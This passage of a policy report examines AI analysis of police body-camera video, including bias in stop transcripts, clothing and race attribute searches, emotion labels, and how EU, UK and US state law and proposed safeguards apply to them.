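The models might have produced this gap by learning that words more common among Black speakers are signs of a stop. About 57% of the encounters with Black civilians in the data were stops, compared with 30% for white and other civilians. To check for this, the researchers trained a model only on encounters with Black civilians, so inferring race from words couldn't help it identify stops. A gap of nearly 7 points remained for both Black and Hispanic civilians.

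That makes race-associated language an unlikely explanation for the whole gap, but transcription errors could still contribute to it. The automatic transcripts had about 31 errors per 100 words, and any difference in error rates by race could distort the results. The researchers also say their results do not establish discriminatory intent.

The team separately examined 1,770 stops from 2023 in which officers had recorded asking for consent to search. The word "consent" appeared in 12.7% of them and "search" in 46.0%. Officers often used vaguer requests, such as "can I check". Phrases like "do you mind" appeared in 20.6% of the encounters with Black civilians and 15.3% of the others. A person who answers "yes" to "do you mind if I search you?" could be refusing or agreeing.

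In earlier work in Oakland, California, Stanford researchers compared officers' language with drivers' recorded race in nearly 1,000 traffic stops and found that officers spoke less respectfully to Black drivers. The police department responded by adding a module on respect to its training. Scientific American reports that officers offered more reassurance and gave more reasons for stops in the four weeks after training than in the four weeks before. This is encouraging, but four weeks is too short to show a lasting change.

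The NYPD's own reviewers identified more than 4,000 improper stops, frisks or searches in 2024, but supervisors imposed formal discipline in only eight incidents. Better software could find more misconduct without leading to more discipline.

### From accountability to investigation

US cities adopted body cameras mainly to hold police to account. The Policing Project traces their spread to the national debate after a police officer shot and killed Michael Brown in 2014. *Developments in the Law*, in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes support from the public, the White House, police officials and police unions. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) called the cameras "a win-win" if they came with privacy protection for civilians.

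A department can start using its body-camera footage for investigations without buying more cameras. If it adds a search tool to help supervisors find officer misconduct, detectives may be able to use the same tool to find civilians.

The R Street Institute reports that the Justice Department awarded Spokane County, Washington, almost $1 million for AI that sorts body-camera video into a searchable index of events such as arrests, pursuits and uses of force. A supervisor could use the index to check whether an arrest was lawful, and a prosecutor could use the same index to find evidence against the person arrested.

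Software for reviewing officers can also label civilians. According to Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy that funded the Arizona trial, the plan included Truleo scores for community members' "gratitude, risk, and noncompliance". A noncompliance score could help a supervisor understand why an officer used force. If the department kept the score and let detectives search it, they could also use it in a later investigation involving that civilian.

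In the civil liberties evaluation of Truleo, the researchers conclude that police increasingly use body cameras as an investigative tool. They blame weak regulation, which leaves many important choices to the police. They propose treating the footage as "civic data" that belongs to the public, so that outside researchers and oversight bodies can use it. Wider access would make it harder for police to ignore evidence of misconduct, but without strict privacy rules it would also expose more people's worst moments to strangers.

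The ACLU objects to searching for civilians because of the scale at which police could do it. Nathan Wessler, one of its lawyers, told MIT Technology Review that Track could lead police to comb through videos they previously had no interest in. Someone who wears the same coat, boots and backpack all winter would have the same profile every day, so police could follow that person across many recordings without matching a face.

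Officers have always been able to watch the recordings themselves, but the time this takes has protected most people from having their movements reconstructed. The software removes that protection. At Northridge, the campus police chief said the university had placed cameras along a route to its administration building, where protesters sometimes gather. A tool that finds assault suspects by their clothes could find protesters the same way.

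### Unions and civil liberties groups

Police unions and civil liberties groups have opposed Truleo, though for partly different reasons. In Vallejo, California, lawyers for the police union sent the chief a grievance and a cease-and-desist notice in January 2022, objecting that the city had introduced the software unilaterally. Open Vallejo (2023) found that a later chief cancelled the contract about a month after taking over. A Truleo representative had reminded him, shortly before his promotion, of flagged incidents that supervisors had not reviewed.

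The Seattle Police Department renewed a two-year, $400,000 contract with Truleo in January 2023, then cancelled it within weeks. Mike Solan, the union president, said officers felt "spied on" and that the department had not told them about the software. Open Vallejo quoted him as saying that the department ended the contract the day he complained to the chief.

The ACLU of Washington had also objected that body cameras collect a great deal of information about civilians, including people not suspected of a crime, according to Axios' *Seattle police stop using AI system to analyze bodycam footage* (2023). The police union's complaint may have mattered more to the department, according to Axios' *Seattle police union accuses department of "spying" on officers* (2023). The Seattle Times reporter Mike Carter found that some police accountability advocates wanted the department to keep Truleo.

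The unions have a reasonable case for notice and for a way to challenge scores. In the New York study, Axon's transcripts were poor at identifying who was speaking, with an error rate of 0.706 on a scale where 0 is perfect. Truleo's error rate may be lower, but an officer scored on someone else's words still needs a way to challenge the score, and the recording can settle the dispute. The risk of such errors justifies letting officers check the results, but it doesn't justify leaving the footage unwatched.

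Civilians have fewer ways to object. Aurora's city council approved a $250,000 contract with Truleo, which the ACLU of Colorado opposed, fearing that police could use the technology to monitor civilians, according to Denver7's *ACLU Colorado opposes AI review of Aurora PD body camera video*. In Popular Science's *Police are paying for AI to analyze body cam audio for 'professionalism'*, Truleo co-founder Anthony Tassone said he would only be "speculating or guessing" about whether civilians could opt out.

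## What existing law permits and forbids

Many laws that limit police video software focus on faces. A ban on facial recognition does not cover searching video for a red jacket, but it may cover searching for a Black man, depending on how the law defines its terms. Some laws cover only software that identifies people, others cover information drawn from a person's body, and New Hampshire's covers automated analysis "of any kind".

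### When is a label biometric?

Montana and Maine sharply limit police use of facial recognition, and San Francisco and Oakland ban nearly all of it. Veritone designed Track with limits on face matching in mind. Ryan Steelberg told MIT Technology Review that the idea came from asking how to help police "if we're not allowed to track people's faces". Veritone says in its marketing that Track follows people without using biometric data, which is information that a machine draws from someone's body or behaviour, such as a fingerprint or the measurements of a face.

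Nathan Wessler of the ACLU thinks the distinction offers people little protection. He told MIT Technology Review that tracking someone by the clothes they wear all winter is "pretty equivalent to face recognition". He added that "biometric data" usually refers to things people can't change, such as faces and fingerprints, but that body size is a less clear case.

Arithmetic supports him. Suppose one person in 100 wears a particular kind of coat, one in 50 the same boots and one in 40 the same backpack. If these choices are independent, one person in 200,000 wears all three, or about three people in a city of 600,000. If one person in five has a matching body size, the expected number falls below one. In practice, people who wear one of these items are more likely to wear the others, and the software mislabels some items, so a search would return more people than this.

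Still, people replace their coats, so the comparison with a face holds for a season rather than ten years. Police also have databases that link faces, but not coats, to names, although a recording may capture the person's name anyway.

Whether Track uses biometric data depends on which law applies. Its matching uses skin tone. The EU AI Act defines biometric data as personal data produced by "specific technical processing" of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, which seems to cover matching by skin tone or build. Veritone could reply that, under the Act's preamble, the term should be interpreted in light of EU data protection law, whose definition also requires that the data allow or confirm someone's identification.

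British law includes that condition. The Data Protection Act 2018, quoted in the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), requires that the data "allows or confirms the unique identification" of a person. Build and skin tone rarely identify someone uniquely on their own, but they might when combined with clothes. Illinois has the narrowest definition of the three. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act lists specific identifiers, such as fingerprints and scans of face geometry, and excludes demographic data and physical descriptions such as height, weight and hair colour. The same match could therefore count as biometric in France but not in Illinois.

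### Race labels under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets conditions for some uses of AI and bans others, and the bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(g), as quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, bans systems that sort individuals "based on their biometric data to deduce or infer their race". The ban also covers inferences about political opinions, trade union membership, beliefs, sex life and sexual orientation. It does not mention gender or age, so in a search for a "Black male" it could apply to "Black" but not to "male".

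A vendor can't avoid the ban by showing that its software is unreliable. *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, a summary by the law firm CMS, includes among its examples of banned systems one that merely "claims to be capable of" deducing race from a voice.

An exception at the end of the article makes it unclear how far the ban applies to police. The ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, such as images, or "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Read broadly, this lets police sort people by race whenever they are doing police work. A narrower reading lets them organise a collection of images but not infer the race of each person in it.

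The broad reading has some support. According to CMS, the European Commission's guidelines exclude the labelling, filtering or categorisation of lawfully acquired biometric datasets from the ban, and mention law enforcement as a possible use. A department could argue that its body-camera archive is such a dataset and that using a race filter on it counts only as filtering.

The rest of the Act fits the narrow reading better. The preamble's examples of the exception are sorting images by hair colour or eye colour, and neither trait is on the banned list. The preamble also exempts Ireland and Denmark from Article 5(1)(g) when their police use biometric categorisation, because both countries have opt-outs from EU policing law. They would not need this exemption if the article never applied to police. *Prohibited practices*, an overview by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, also treats biometric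 categorisation for law enforcement as prohibited by the Act, and traces the prohibition to the EU's data protection powers.

A police force in most of the EU would therefore take a serious legal risk by using a race filter such as VIDIZMO's. Only the EU's Court of Justice can definitively settle what the exception means. The law is even less clear on skin tone, which the article doesn't mention. A force might argue that "dark skin" describes a colour and infers nothing, but that argument would be hard to defend if officers used the filter to find Black people.

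Searching by clothing is an easier way around the ban. A headscarf is not part of the body, so software that finds headscarves doesn't need biometric data. In many European cities, a search for headscarves would return mostly Muslim women, without the software inferring anyone's religion.

The Law Enforcement Directive, a separate EU law, partly fills these gaps. It allows police to process personal data that reveals racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs or similar facts only when "strictly necessary", and it forbids profiling that leads to discrimination on those grounds. These rules can apply to a video search for headscarves because they cover data whether or not it is biometric, but each force initially decides what is necessary.

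### Whose emotions the workplace ban protects

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A police officer on the street is at work, but a driver the officer has stopped usually is not, so the ban may not protect the driver.

Suppose a department runs software over a recording of a traffic stop and scores both voices for anger. The ban covers the officer's score, because an employer is reading a worker's emotions, but not the driver's. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) make the same distinction for call centres, which may use voice software to track their customers' anger but not their employees'.

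The ban thus protects officers more than the people they film, though it leaves gaps for officers too. The Commission's guidelines limit the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or a tone of voice. It would cover TrustStat's tone scores, but probably not a system like Truleo that works from a transcript. The safety exception could also allow an alert that an officer is in danger. It is a poor fit for a score of an officer's professionalism, because the guidelines confine "safety" to protecting life and health.

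The article's wording might protect some civilians, such as a cashier whom police interview in a shop after a robbery, because the cashier is in a workplace and the article refers to the emotions of "a natural person", not an employee. But the police are not the cashier's employer, and the call-centre example suggests that the Commission would not extend the ban this far.

Police may still have to meet other conditions before they score the driver, because the Act lists emotion recognition as high-risk. Its definition of emotion recognition includes inferring intentions, so it could cover a warning that someone is about to attack. The definition excludes detecting an obvious expression or movement, such as a frown or a raised voice, unless the software uses it to infer an emotion.

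### High-risk duties, postponed to December 2027

Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical records, design for human oversight and state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The accuracy requirement would give police new information, since vendors of attribute software usually publish no error rates. Public bodies must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it.

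The EU AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new date for stand-alone systems as 2 December 2027. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists law enforcement among the affected uses and explains that technical standards and official guidelines were not ready. Until December 2027, a European police force can score a civilian's anger without meeting any of those duties.

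Even after that date, the duties will not cover every label, because they apply to biometric categorisation by "sensitive or protected attributes". According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, exclude software that assigns an age or gender to customers, because EU data protection law does not list either trait as specially protected data. That reasoning depends on the label, not on who uses it, so a police filter for "male" would probably be excluded too. Sorting people by ethnic origin is high-risk, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*.

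The Act also lists as high-risk software that police use to profile people while investigating crimes. EU law defines profiling to include automated analysis of someone's behaviour, location or movements. A single search for a red jacket is unlikely to count as profiling, but a timeline of everywhere the wearer went might. The draft guidelines don't examine this in detail. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte, they closely cover five of the eight areas in the Act, and law enforcement is not one of them.

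People filmed by police may never know that software has labelled them. The Act normally requires organisations that use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation to tell the people exposed to it, but it exempts uses that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime.

### Four US states and three searches

The United States has no comparable federal statute. A bill introduced in October 2024, H.R. 9954, would have stopped federal officers and many state and local agencies from using facial recognition or other remote biometric surveillance on body-camera footage, according to the R Street Institute. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. For now, the rules come from states and cities. Three sample searches, for "red jacket", "Black male" and "angry", show how much those rules differ.

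Oregon requires police agencies with body cameras to have a policy that prohibits the use of "facial recognition or other biometric matching technology" to analyse the recordings. Because the wording refers to matching, police can probably still search for a red jacket, which is not biometric data, or for a label such as "Black male" or "angry", which describes a person without comparing them with anyone. The prohibition is more likely to cover re-identification, because a tool that uses build and skin tone to link one person across clips compares bodies.

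New Hampshire's law is far broader. It forbids anyone to subject body-camera recordings to "automated analysis or analytics of any kind", including facial recognition, unless the same section authorises it. This covers all three searches, whether or not a feature such as a jacket counts as biometric. The same wording appears to rule out software that reviews officers' conduct, even when it analyses only sound, so the state loses a possible way to find misconduct.

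Illinois's body-camera act regulates when officers must record, how long departments keep recordings and who may see them, but it appears to place no specific limit on attribute searches. Under the act, a department can use a recording to discipline an officer only in certain cases, such as those involving a complaint or a use of force. As in the EU, officers have a protection that the people they record lack. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act does not protect those people either, because it excludes physical descriptions and exempts government agencies and contractors working for them.

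In 2019 California's legislature passed AB 1215, a three-year ban on biometric surveillance with police body cameras, which expired on 1 January 2023. A 2022 bill to make the ban permanent, SB 1038, failed in the state senate. In 2023 Assembly member Lori Wilson introduced AB 1034 to restore it. In *AB 1034* (2023), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed ending the new ban after three years instead of ten. More than 50 civil rights and social justice groups supported the bill, and more than 20 law enforcement organisations opposed it. AB 1034 did not become law.

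The committee argued mainly from evidence about faces. It cited Bryan's dissertation, in which body-camera face matching had error rates as high as 100% when the wearer was moving. But the bill's definitions reach well beyond face matching:

- Biometric data is a "physiological, biological, or behavioral characteristic" that can establish identity, alone or combined with other information.
- The ban covers software that generates "surveillance information" about someone from biometric data, even if it identifies nobody.
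- Surveillance information includes "any information about a known or unknown individual", with gender as an example, and assessments of "sentiment, state of mind, or level of dangerousness".

The bill would have forbidden a search for "Black male", because it uses the face, skin or build to produce information about an unknown person. It would also have forbidden a search for "angry" people based on faces or voices. If software judged anger only from the words in a transcript, a vendor could argue that it used no biometric data. A search for a red jacket would probably have remained legal, because a jacket is not a bodily characteristic. The stored features might still have posed a legal problem, since they can reflect skin tone.

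The committee described AB 1215 as a ban on biometric surveillance "for the purpose of identifying individuals", which would not cover a label that names nobody. The second branch of the definition in AB 1034 does not require that purpose. A court would normally give more weight to a statute's words than to a committee's summary, but a police department could have cited the summary to defend a gender filter.

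| State law | "Red jacket" | "Black male" | "Angry" | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | In force |
| New Hampshire | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | In force |
| Illinois body-camera act | No specific limit | No specific limit | No specific limit | In force |
| California AB 1034 | Probably allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden if based on face or voice | Never became law |

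AB 1034's ban also covered asking another agency or company to run the software. The committee noted that San Francisco police might have got around the city's own ban this way. The bill let people sue for a court order to stop a violation but did not provide for damages.

### Race and the power to stop someone

The US Constitution limits what officers can do with a video search result. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and a stop is a seizure. The Fourteenth Amendment guarantees equal protection, which restricts intentional racial discrimination.

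In *United States v. Brignoni-Ponce* (1975), the Supreme Court held that Border Patrol officers could not stop a car near the Mexican border solely because its occupants looked Mexican, though appearance could be one relevant factor. In September 2025, the Court let immigration agents in the Los Angeles area resume stops that a lower court had restricted, including stops based on apparent ethnicity combined with language, location or type of work. The majority did not explain its decision. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in a concurrence that ethnicity alone cannot justify a stop.

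A result for "Black male" therefore cannot justify a stop on its own. Whether police may run the search is a separate question. In *Brown v. City of Oneonta* (2000), a federal appeals court considered what was in effect the same search, done by hand. A woman attacked in upstate New York in 1992 described a young Black man who had cut his hand. Police obtained a list of Black students at the local college. Over several days, they then stopped and questioned more than 200 non-white people and looked at their hands, but didn't find the attacker.

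The court held that the police had not violated equal protection by following a victim's description that included race. But it let some people pursue claims that officers had seized them unlawfully, because race and gender alone do not amount to reasonable suspicion. On that reasoning, detectives with a witness's description could probably run a race filter, as long as officers had grounds beyond race and gender before they stopped anyone. Equal protection would be a much stronger objection if detectives had no description and ran the filter because they assumed a robber was probably Black. To raise that objection, the person stopped would first have to find out about the search.

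### Following one person for weeks

People generally have no constitutional right to stop an officer from watching them in public, but long-term tracking can be different. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police conducted a search, and so generally needed a warrant, when they obtained at least seven days of a suspect's phone location records. The Court added that it was not questioning "conventional surveillance techniques and tools, such as security cameras".

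A 2021 case comes closer to attribute tracking. Baltimore police had hired a company to photograph most of the city from planes during the day. Each person appeared as a dot about one pixel wide, and police kept the images for 45 days. A federal appeals court held that using the images was a search, because analysts could follow a dot and work out who the person was from where they went. If people have a constitutional interest in their movements even when the recordings show neither their faces nor their clothes, it should not matter whether Track is "biometric".

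Other rulings favour the police. In *United States v. Tuggle*, also decided in 2021, a different appeals court allowed officers to film a man's home from utility poles for about 18 months without a warrant. Body cameras also rarely record any one person. Someone might pass a recording officer twice a week, whereas the phone records in *Carpenter* contained about 100 location points a day. A court is more likely to object if police combine body cameras with fixed cameras, drones and doorbell cameras, as Track allows.

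There is little direct guidance on biometrics. As of 2020, no state or federal court had decided how the Fourth Amendment applies to facial recognition, according to a background paper from that year quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

### Britain's plan for a new law

British police rely on common law powers and on data protection, equality and human rights law. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition had breached privacy, data protection and equality law. Liberty, the civil liberties group that represented the claimant, considers the safeguards introduced since then insufficient.

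Like the EU directive, the Data Protection Act 2018 treats data revealing racial or ethnic origin as sensitive whether or not it is biometric, so police need a strong justification to label someone "Black". Labels such as "red jacket" and "angry" don't automatically get the same protection.

In December 2025, the Home Office asked the public whether a new law should cover three classes of technology. Biometric technologies match faces, fingerprints or DNA. Inferential technologies analyse the body and its movements to infer things such as emotions or actions. Object recognition finds belongings. The Home Office gives the example of police searching hundreds of hours of CCTV for a wanted man by the colour and style of his jacket, which resembles the searches described in the rest of this report.

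"Red jacket" and "angry" fit easily into the last two classes, but "Black male" is harder to classify. It doesn't identify a particular person, and race is neither an object nor an action. The best fit is inferential technology, which the Home Office defined broadly as inferring "information about the person", though none of its examples involves race, gender or age.

The Home Office also treated clothing more lightly in the consultation. It wrote that the use of biometric and inferential technology should always be "necessary" and "proportionate", but left out object recognition. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), Liberty argues for including it. Liberty compares object recognition to number-plate cameras, because police can use a licence plate to identify and follow someone even though it isn't biometric. Liberty also points out that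 the EU's ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and schools.

The consultation closed on 12 February 2026 with 1,261 completed online responses and 588 by email, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). The Home Office did not treat the responses as representative of public opinion. On 4 November it responded with a plan for a new statute. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), the Home Office promises rules on "biometrics, facial recognition, and similar technologies" that will cover other public bodies as well as the police. An independent body will monitor compliance.

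That body could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a technology if it breaks the rules, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The Home Office also promises independent tests for bias by age, gender and race in any technology that law enforcement uses. The announcement gives no example of a clothing search or an emotion label, and its only specific rule about when police may use a tool concerns facial recognition.

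As Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster oversees police use of both technologies. He welcomed the plan but said that it "lacks detail in a number of key areas". In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks who will decide whether a particular use works and is acceptable. He expects facial recognition to spread to body-worn video and wants Parliament to be able to add other technologies to the law later. The government had not yet put its Police Reform Bill before Parliament when he wrote on 17 November.

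## Proposed limits on police use and who enforces them

Researchers, civil liberties groups and some police forces have proposed rules to fill the gaps in existing law. Some of these rules would forbid certain labels, while others would control why police may search, who has to approve the search, or what an officer may do with the result. The rules work only if someone outside the investigation can tell when police have broken them, so enforcement depends heavily on testing, record-keeping and disclosure.

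### Forbidding a label

California's AB 1034 would have stopped police from using body-camera software to infer race, gender or state of mind from someone's body. Civil rights groups supported it and law enforcement organisations opposed it. A ban like this protects people from searches that single out their race and from officers who treat them as dangerous because software labelled them angry.

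Police would lose little by giving up emotion labels, because no public test shows that software can tell from police video what a person feels. They would lose more by giving up race labels, at least when a witness remembers nothing about a suspect's clothes.

The main weakness of such bans is that police can get round them. An investigator could search for headscarves, or select one person and ask for others who look similar. Veritone Track uses skin tone for this comparison. A ban would have to cover typed queries and similarity searches as well as menu options. Blocking the word "Black" would also stop searches for a black jacket, but current language models can distinguish the two meanings.

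The R Street Institute wants lawmakers to let police experiment within clear limits rather than impose bans, and notes that several states that had restricted some uses of AI are reconsidering. This approach is reasonable for clothing search, because better cameras and models can reduce the errors. It is less convincing for emotion labels, because a clearer image of someone scowling still doesn't show the reason for the scowl.

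### Limiting the purpose

The Policing Project wants cities to make clear that police may not use software bought for accountability for surveillance. It is concerned about bystanders, who never dealt with the police and did not expect to end up in a police record.

California's Racial and Identity Profiling Advisory (RIPA) Board has considered putting a similar rule into state law. Its *State and Local Policies*, a June 2026 draft that the full board had not adopted, would bar agencies from using body-camera review software for "surveilling or investigating civilians". The draft predicts that such uses would most affect communities that are already overpoliced.

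The sources supporting this limit are not fully independent of one another. Barry Friedman, who directs the Policing Project, also worked on *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, the civil liberties evaluation of Truleo that the RIPA draft relies on heavily.

The RIPA proposal would severely restrict police investigations. It has no exception for murder or kidnapping, and a court might decide that looking for a missing child counts as investigating civilians. A detective trying to find a kidnapper could still watch a hundred hours of video, but could not use the review software to choose which hour to watch first.

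Officers could also object that the rule lets the software examine only them. R Street cites a 2025 study in which officers considered AI review significantly less fair than review by a supervisor, even when the supervisor picked recordings at random.

One compromise would be to let police use the analytics only for listed crimes. New Orleans restricted facial recognition this way in 2022, limiting it to violent felonies. R Street proposes a looser rule for body-camera archives. Police could search old footage for minor infractions by officers or civilians only if they had a formal complaint or a "specific investigative need". The second condition could allow almost any search, because a detective can usually describe such a need.

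R Street would also bar police from using body cameras to monitor peaceful protests, except for crowd control or to investigate unlawful conduct. This would protect a small vigil well, but at a large march someone will probably block a road or break a window, and the exception would then let police film the crowd. A stricter rule could let police search the footage only for the person who broke the window and require them to delete the rest on schedule.

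### Stored video and live alerts

R Street would require at least reasonable suspicion, and perhaps a warrant, for any facial recognition or "real-time analysis" of body-camera video. An officer can act on a wrong live alert and stop somebody within seconds, before anyone has checked it.

Reasonable suspicion normally concerns a particular person, but live software scans everyone who passes the camera. In R Street's county fair example, deputies have good reason to look for one missing girl but no reason to suspect the other visitors. The rule would make more sense if it required evidence that the person sought is probably nearby. Police then couldn't scan a fair two counties away unless they had a reason to think she had gone there.

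Live alerts need stronger protection against mistaken stops, but a strict rule for live alerts does not limit searches of archived video. One archive search can cover months of someone's movements, so these searches need stronger protection against tracking.

Some companies and police forces have set their own limits. Motorola Solutions told the Associated Press that it could add facial recognition to body cameras but had "intentionally abstained" from using it for proactive identification, according to the Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*. The company can lift this voluntary limit at any time and did not rule out doing so.

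### Who has to approve it

A supervisor's approval is the quickest safeguard, taking only a few minutes, but it is weak because supervisors and detectives work for the same department and share its goals. NYPD supervisors missed many of the unlawful stops that the court's monitor found.

A judge is more independent, but a warrant takes longer and is poorly suited to attribute searches. Warrants usually describe a particular place to search or person to seize, while a search for anyone in a red hoodie might return 200 people. A judge could still limit the search to certain streets and hours, which would protect most of the people in the archive. Police would need an exception for emergencies such as a kidnapping.

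Supervisors and judges approve single searches, but an elected body can decide whether police should have the software at all. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) promotes a model law, Community Control Over Police Surveillance, that requires a city council's approval before police acquire or use surveillance technology. The researchers who evaluated Truleo also call for democratic authorisation. The RIPA draft would instead require an agency to hear public comments at a regular public meeting before using review software, as California already requires for licence-plate readers, but the agency could go ahead even if the public objected.

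Cities often buy many tools under one contract, which weakens council votes as a limit on any one tool. Wu (2026), in *Sacramento’s $17.7M Axon contract buys body cameras, AI video tools*, reports that Sacramento officials renewed a contract that also covers drone detection. An official who wants body cameras but not a new video search tool must accept or reject both if they come in the same vote. A council can avoid this by voting on each type of analysis separately.

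Software updates cause a similar problem, because a vendor can add a gender filter years after the council approved the system. For licence-plate readers, the RIPA draft would require a new public hearing whenever an agency plans to expand what a system does or collects. Its recommendation for body-camera software mentions only a hearing before the programme starts. Body-camera software needs the rule about expansions at least as much, because an update can add a new label to years of old footage.

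Police could fairly object that councils are slow and that few members can judge a vendor's accuracy claims. Without test results, a council may be relying only on those claims when it approves a tool.

### What a match allows an officer to do

R Street would let police treat a match only as a lead, which a person must verify before anyone acts on it. It also wants people to make the final decision on every arrest. A stricter rule would bar officers from stopping someone on a match alone, which would protect people who happen to wear the same clothes as a suspect.

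A false-arrest case in New Orleans shows why human judgement alone isn't enough. In January 2020, Michael Celestine stepped outside a friend's house in a white puffer jacket, talked to a friend and smoked a cigarette. An officer watching a city camera from a mile away thought he looked suspicious. Police chased, tased and arrested him, and he spent more than a year in custody before the charges failed. The ACLU sued the police, and the case settled in his favour. R Street's account doesn't mention any software in the decision to single him out.

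A no-stop rule therefore needs to define what counts as support for a match. A victim's recognition or stolen property in plain sight should count, but a second officer's view that someone looks suspicious should not. Under the rule, police would sometimes miss an arrest because the suspect walked away while an officer looked for more evidence. An officer could also evade the rule by giving another reason for the stop.

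Courts can exclude evidence from an unlawful stop, and prosecutors can refuse a case much earlier. The prosecuting attorney's office in King County, Washington, refuses reports that officers wrote with AI, according to the R Street Institute. A prosecutor could likewise refuse cases in which officers didn't disclose an attribute search. This policy would not need a new statute, but the next prosecutor could drop it.

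### A useful test before purchase

R Street wants regular accuracy benchmarks that independent auditors can examine. The Truleo evaluators want independent tests of vendors' claims, and the RIPA draft discusses having vendors disclose how they built their models and checked the results. None gives a full test plan for attribute search, but the errors researchers have found suggest what one should cover.

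The footage should be original files from the department's own body cameras. It should include night scenes, infrared video, physical struggles and people partly out of frame, in roughly the proportions that officers record them. The TrustStat evaluation left out most of these conditions.

Testers should report precision and recall for each attribute, at the threshold the department plans to use. To measure recall to within a margin m, they need about

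n = 1.96² · r(1 − r) / m²

people who have the attribute, where r is the expected recall. For a recall of 80% and a margin of 5 percentage points, n is about 246. These need to be 246 different people, not 246 frames.

If one person in 100 carries the item, testers would have to label nearly 25,000 people to find 246 carriers. At ten seconds each, that takes about 68 hours. They could do it faster by asking volunteers in known clothes to walk past officers. That would measure recall well, but they would still need ordinary footage to measure precision.

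Volunteers can also state their own race, gender and age so that testers can compare errors across groups. Detecting a gap as large as 80% recall for one group and 70% for another takes about 290 people with the attribute in each group. A test with 20 people per group would usually miss that gap, and the vendor could then truthfully report that it found no significant difference.

The testers should not depend on the vendor for their fee or their footage. The department should publish the results before the council votes, including those for attributes that failed, and should repeat the test after a major software update. Small departments that cannot afford this could share one test if they use similar cameras, though each should still check a sample of its own footage.

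A certificate can't replace a local test. Corsight AI, which makes facial recognition software, received a performance mark from the British Standards Institution after an independent assessment. Essex Police in England paused its use of Corsight's software for further evaluation after an initial assessment indicated possible demographic bias, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. The two assessments may have examined different conditions, so a police force has good reason to test the software under its own.

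### Search logs and deletion

California requires agencies to consider permanently keeping records of who accessed body-camera footage, and whether an outside storage company's system has a built-in audit trail. These are useful protections against tampering, but a record that a detective opened a video doesn't show how the detective found it.

For attribute searches, a log would need to record:

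- who searched, when, and for which case
- the exact words or filters, and the places and dates searched
- the threshold and the version of the software
- how many people the software returned, and which results the investigator opened
- any stop, arrest or other action that followed

An auditor reading the log could then see that a detective had searched for "Black male" with no witness description in the case file. R Street suggests a civilian review board, an inspector general or an ombudsman for this role. Police may object that the entries would reveal active investigations, but the department could show them to the auditor immediately and publish only totals until the cases close.

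California tells agencies to consider keeping routine footage for at least 60 days, and footage involving force, arrests or complaints for at least two years. The RIPA draft would require longer retention so that researchers can study changes in policing, but leaves the number of years blank. It also cites a January 2026 Los Angeles Times report on a proposal that would let Los Angeles police delete nearly 12 million videos.

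Keeping footage longer helps researchers find patterns of misconduct and helps defendants find alibis, but it also lets detectives search recordings of more people. Departments could reduce this conflict by moving routine footage after 60 days to an archive that detectives cannot search but that auditors, researchers and defence lawyers can use under court or oversight rules. When a department deletes a video, it should also delete the labels and numerical features stored with it, or descriptions of the people in the video will remain.

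Redacting footage to protect privacy makes outside access expensive. R Street, citing a 2023 city study, reports that Spokane's police spend about 11 minutes of staff time and $8.36 redacting each minute of raw footage. At that rate, an hour of video would take about 11 hours and cost about $500. Software can do some of the redaction.

The RIPA draft also describes a "data trust", which would control who sees what and might give researchers only transcripts. Transcripts would be enough to study officers' language, but not to check whether software mislabels people's clothes or race, which requires the video.

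### Telling the defence

R Street recommends giving defence lawyers copies of the relevant footage within a day or two of an arrest, if possible. This would help with alibis, but the footage alone wouldn't show that police found the client through a software search.

A disclosure rule should cover the search as well as the video. The search log would show the defence the query, the threshold and the number of results. If the defendant was the 180th result and police never investigated the first 179, a jury should probably hear about it.

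The RIPA draft goes further, suggesting that lawmakers could require police to make their analysis software available to public defenders and oversight bodies from the time of purchase. R Street reports that 70 public defender offices already use a separate program, JusticeText, which turns video into searchable text. But lawyers can use it to search only the recordings they have received, and police may not have handed over video that would clear a client.

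A defence lawyer with access to the whole archive could use it to trace a frightened witness. Requiring court approval for each search would reduce that risk, but it would put the defence at a disadvantage unless detectives needed approval too.

### Axon's ethics board and its successor

Axon supplies so many US police departments that it has more influence over body-camera software than most city councils. In 2019, its outside ethics board concluded that facial recognition wasn't reliable enough to justify its use on police cameras. Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, said that year that the company would not put face matching on its body cameras (Malwarebytes, *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams*, 2025).

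Company oversight succeeded here. One decision kept the feature off cameras nationwide, including in states with no law against it. But the board could only advise the company.

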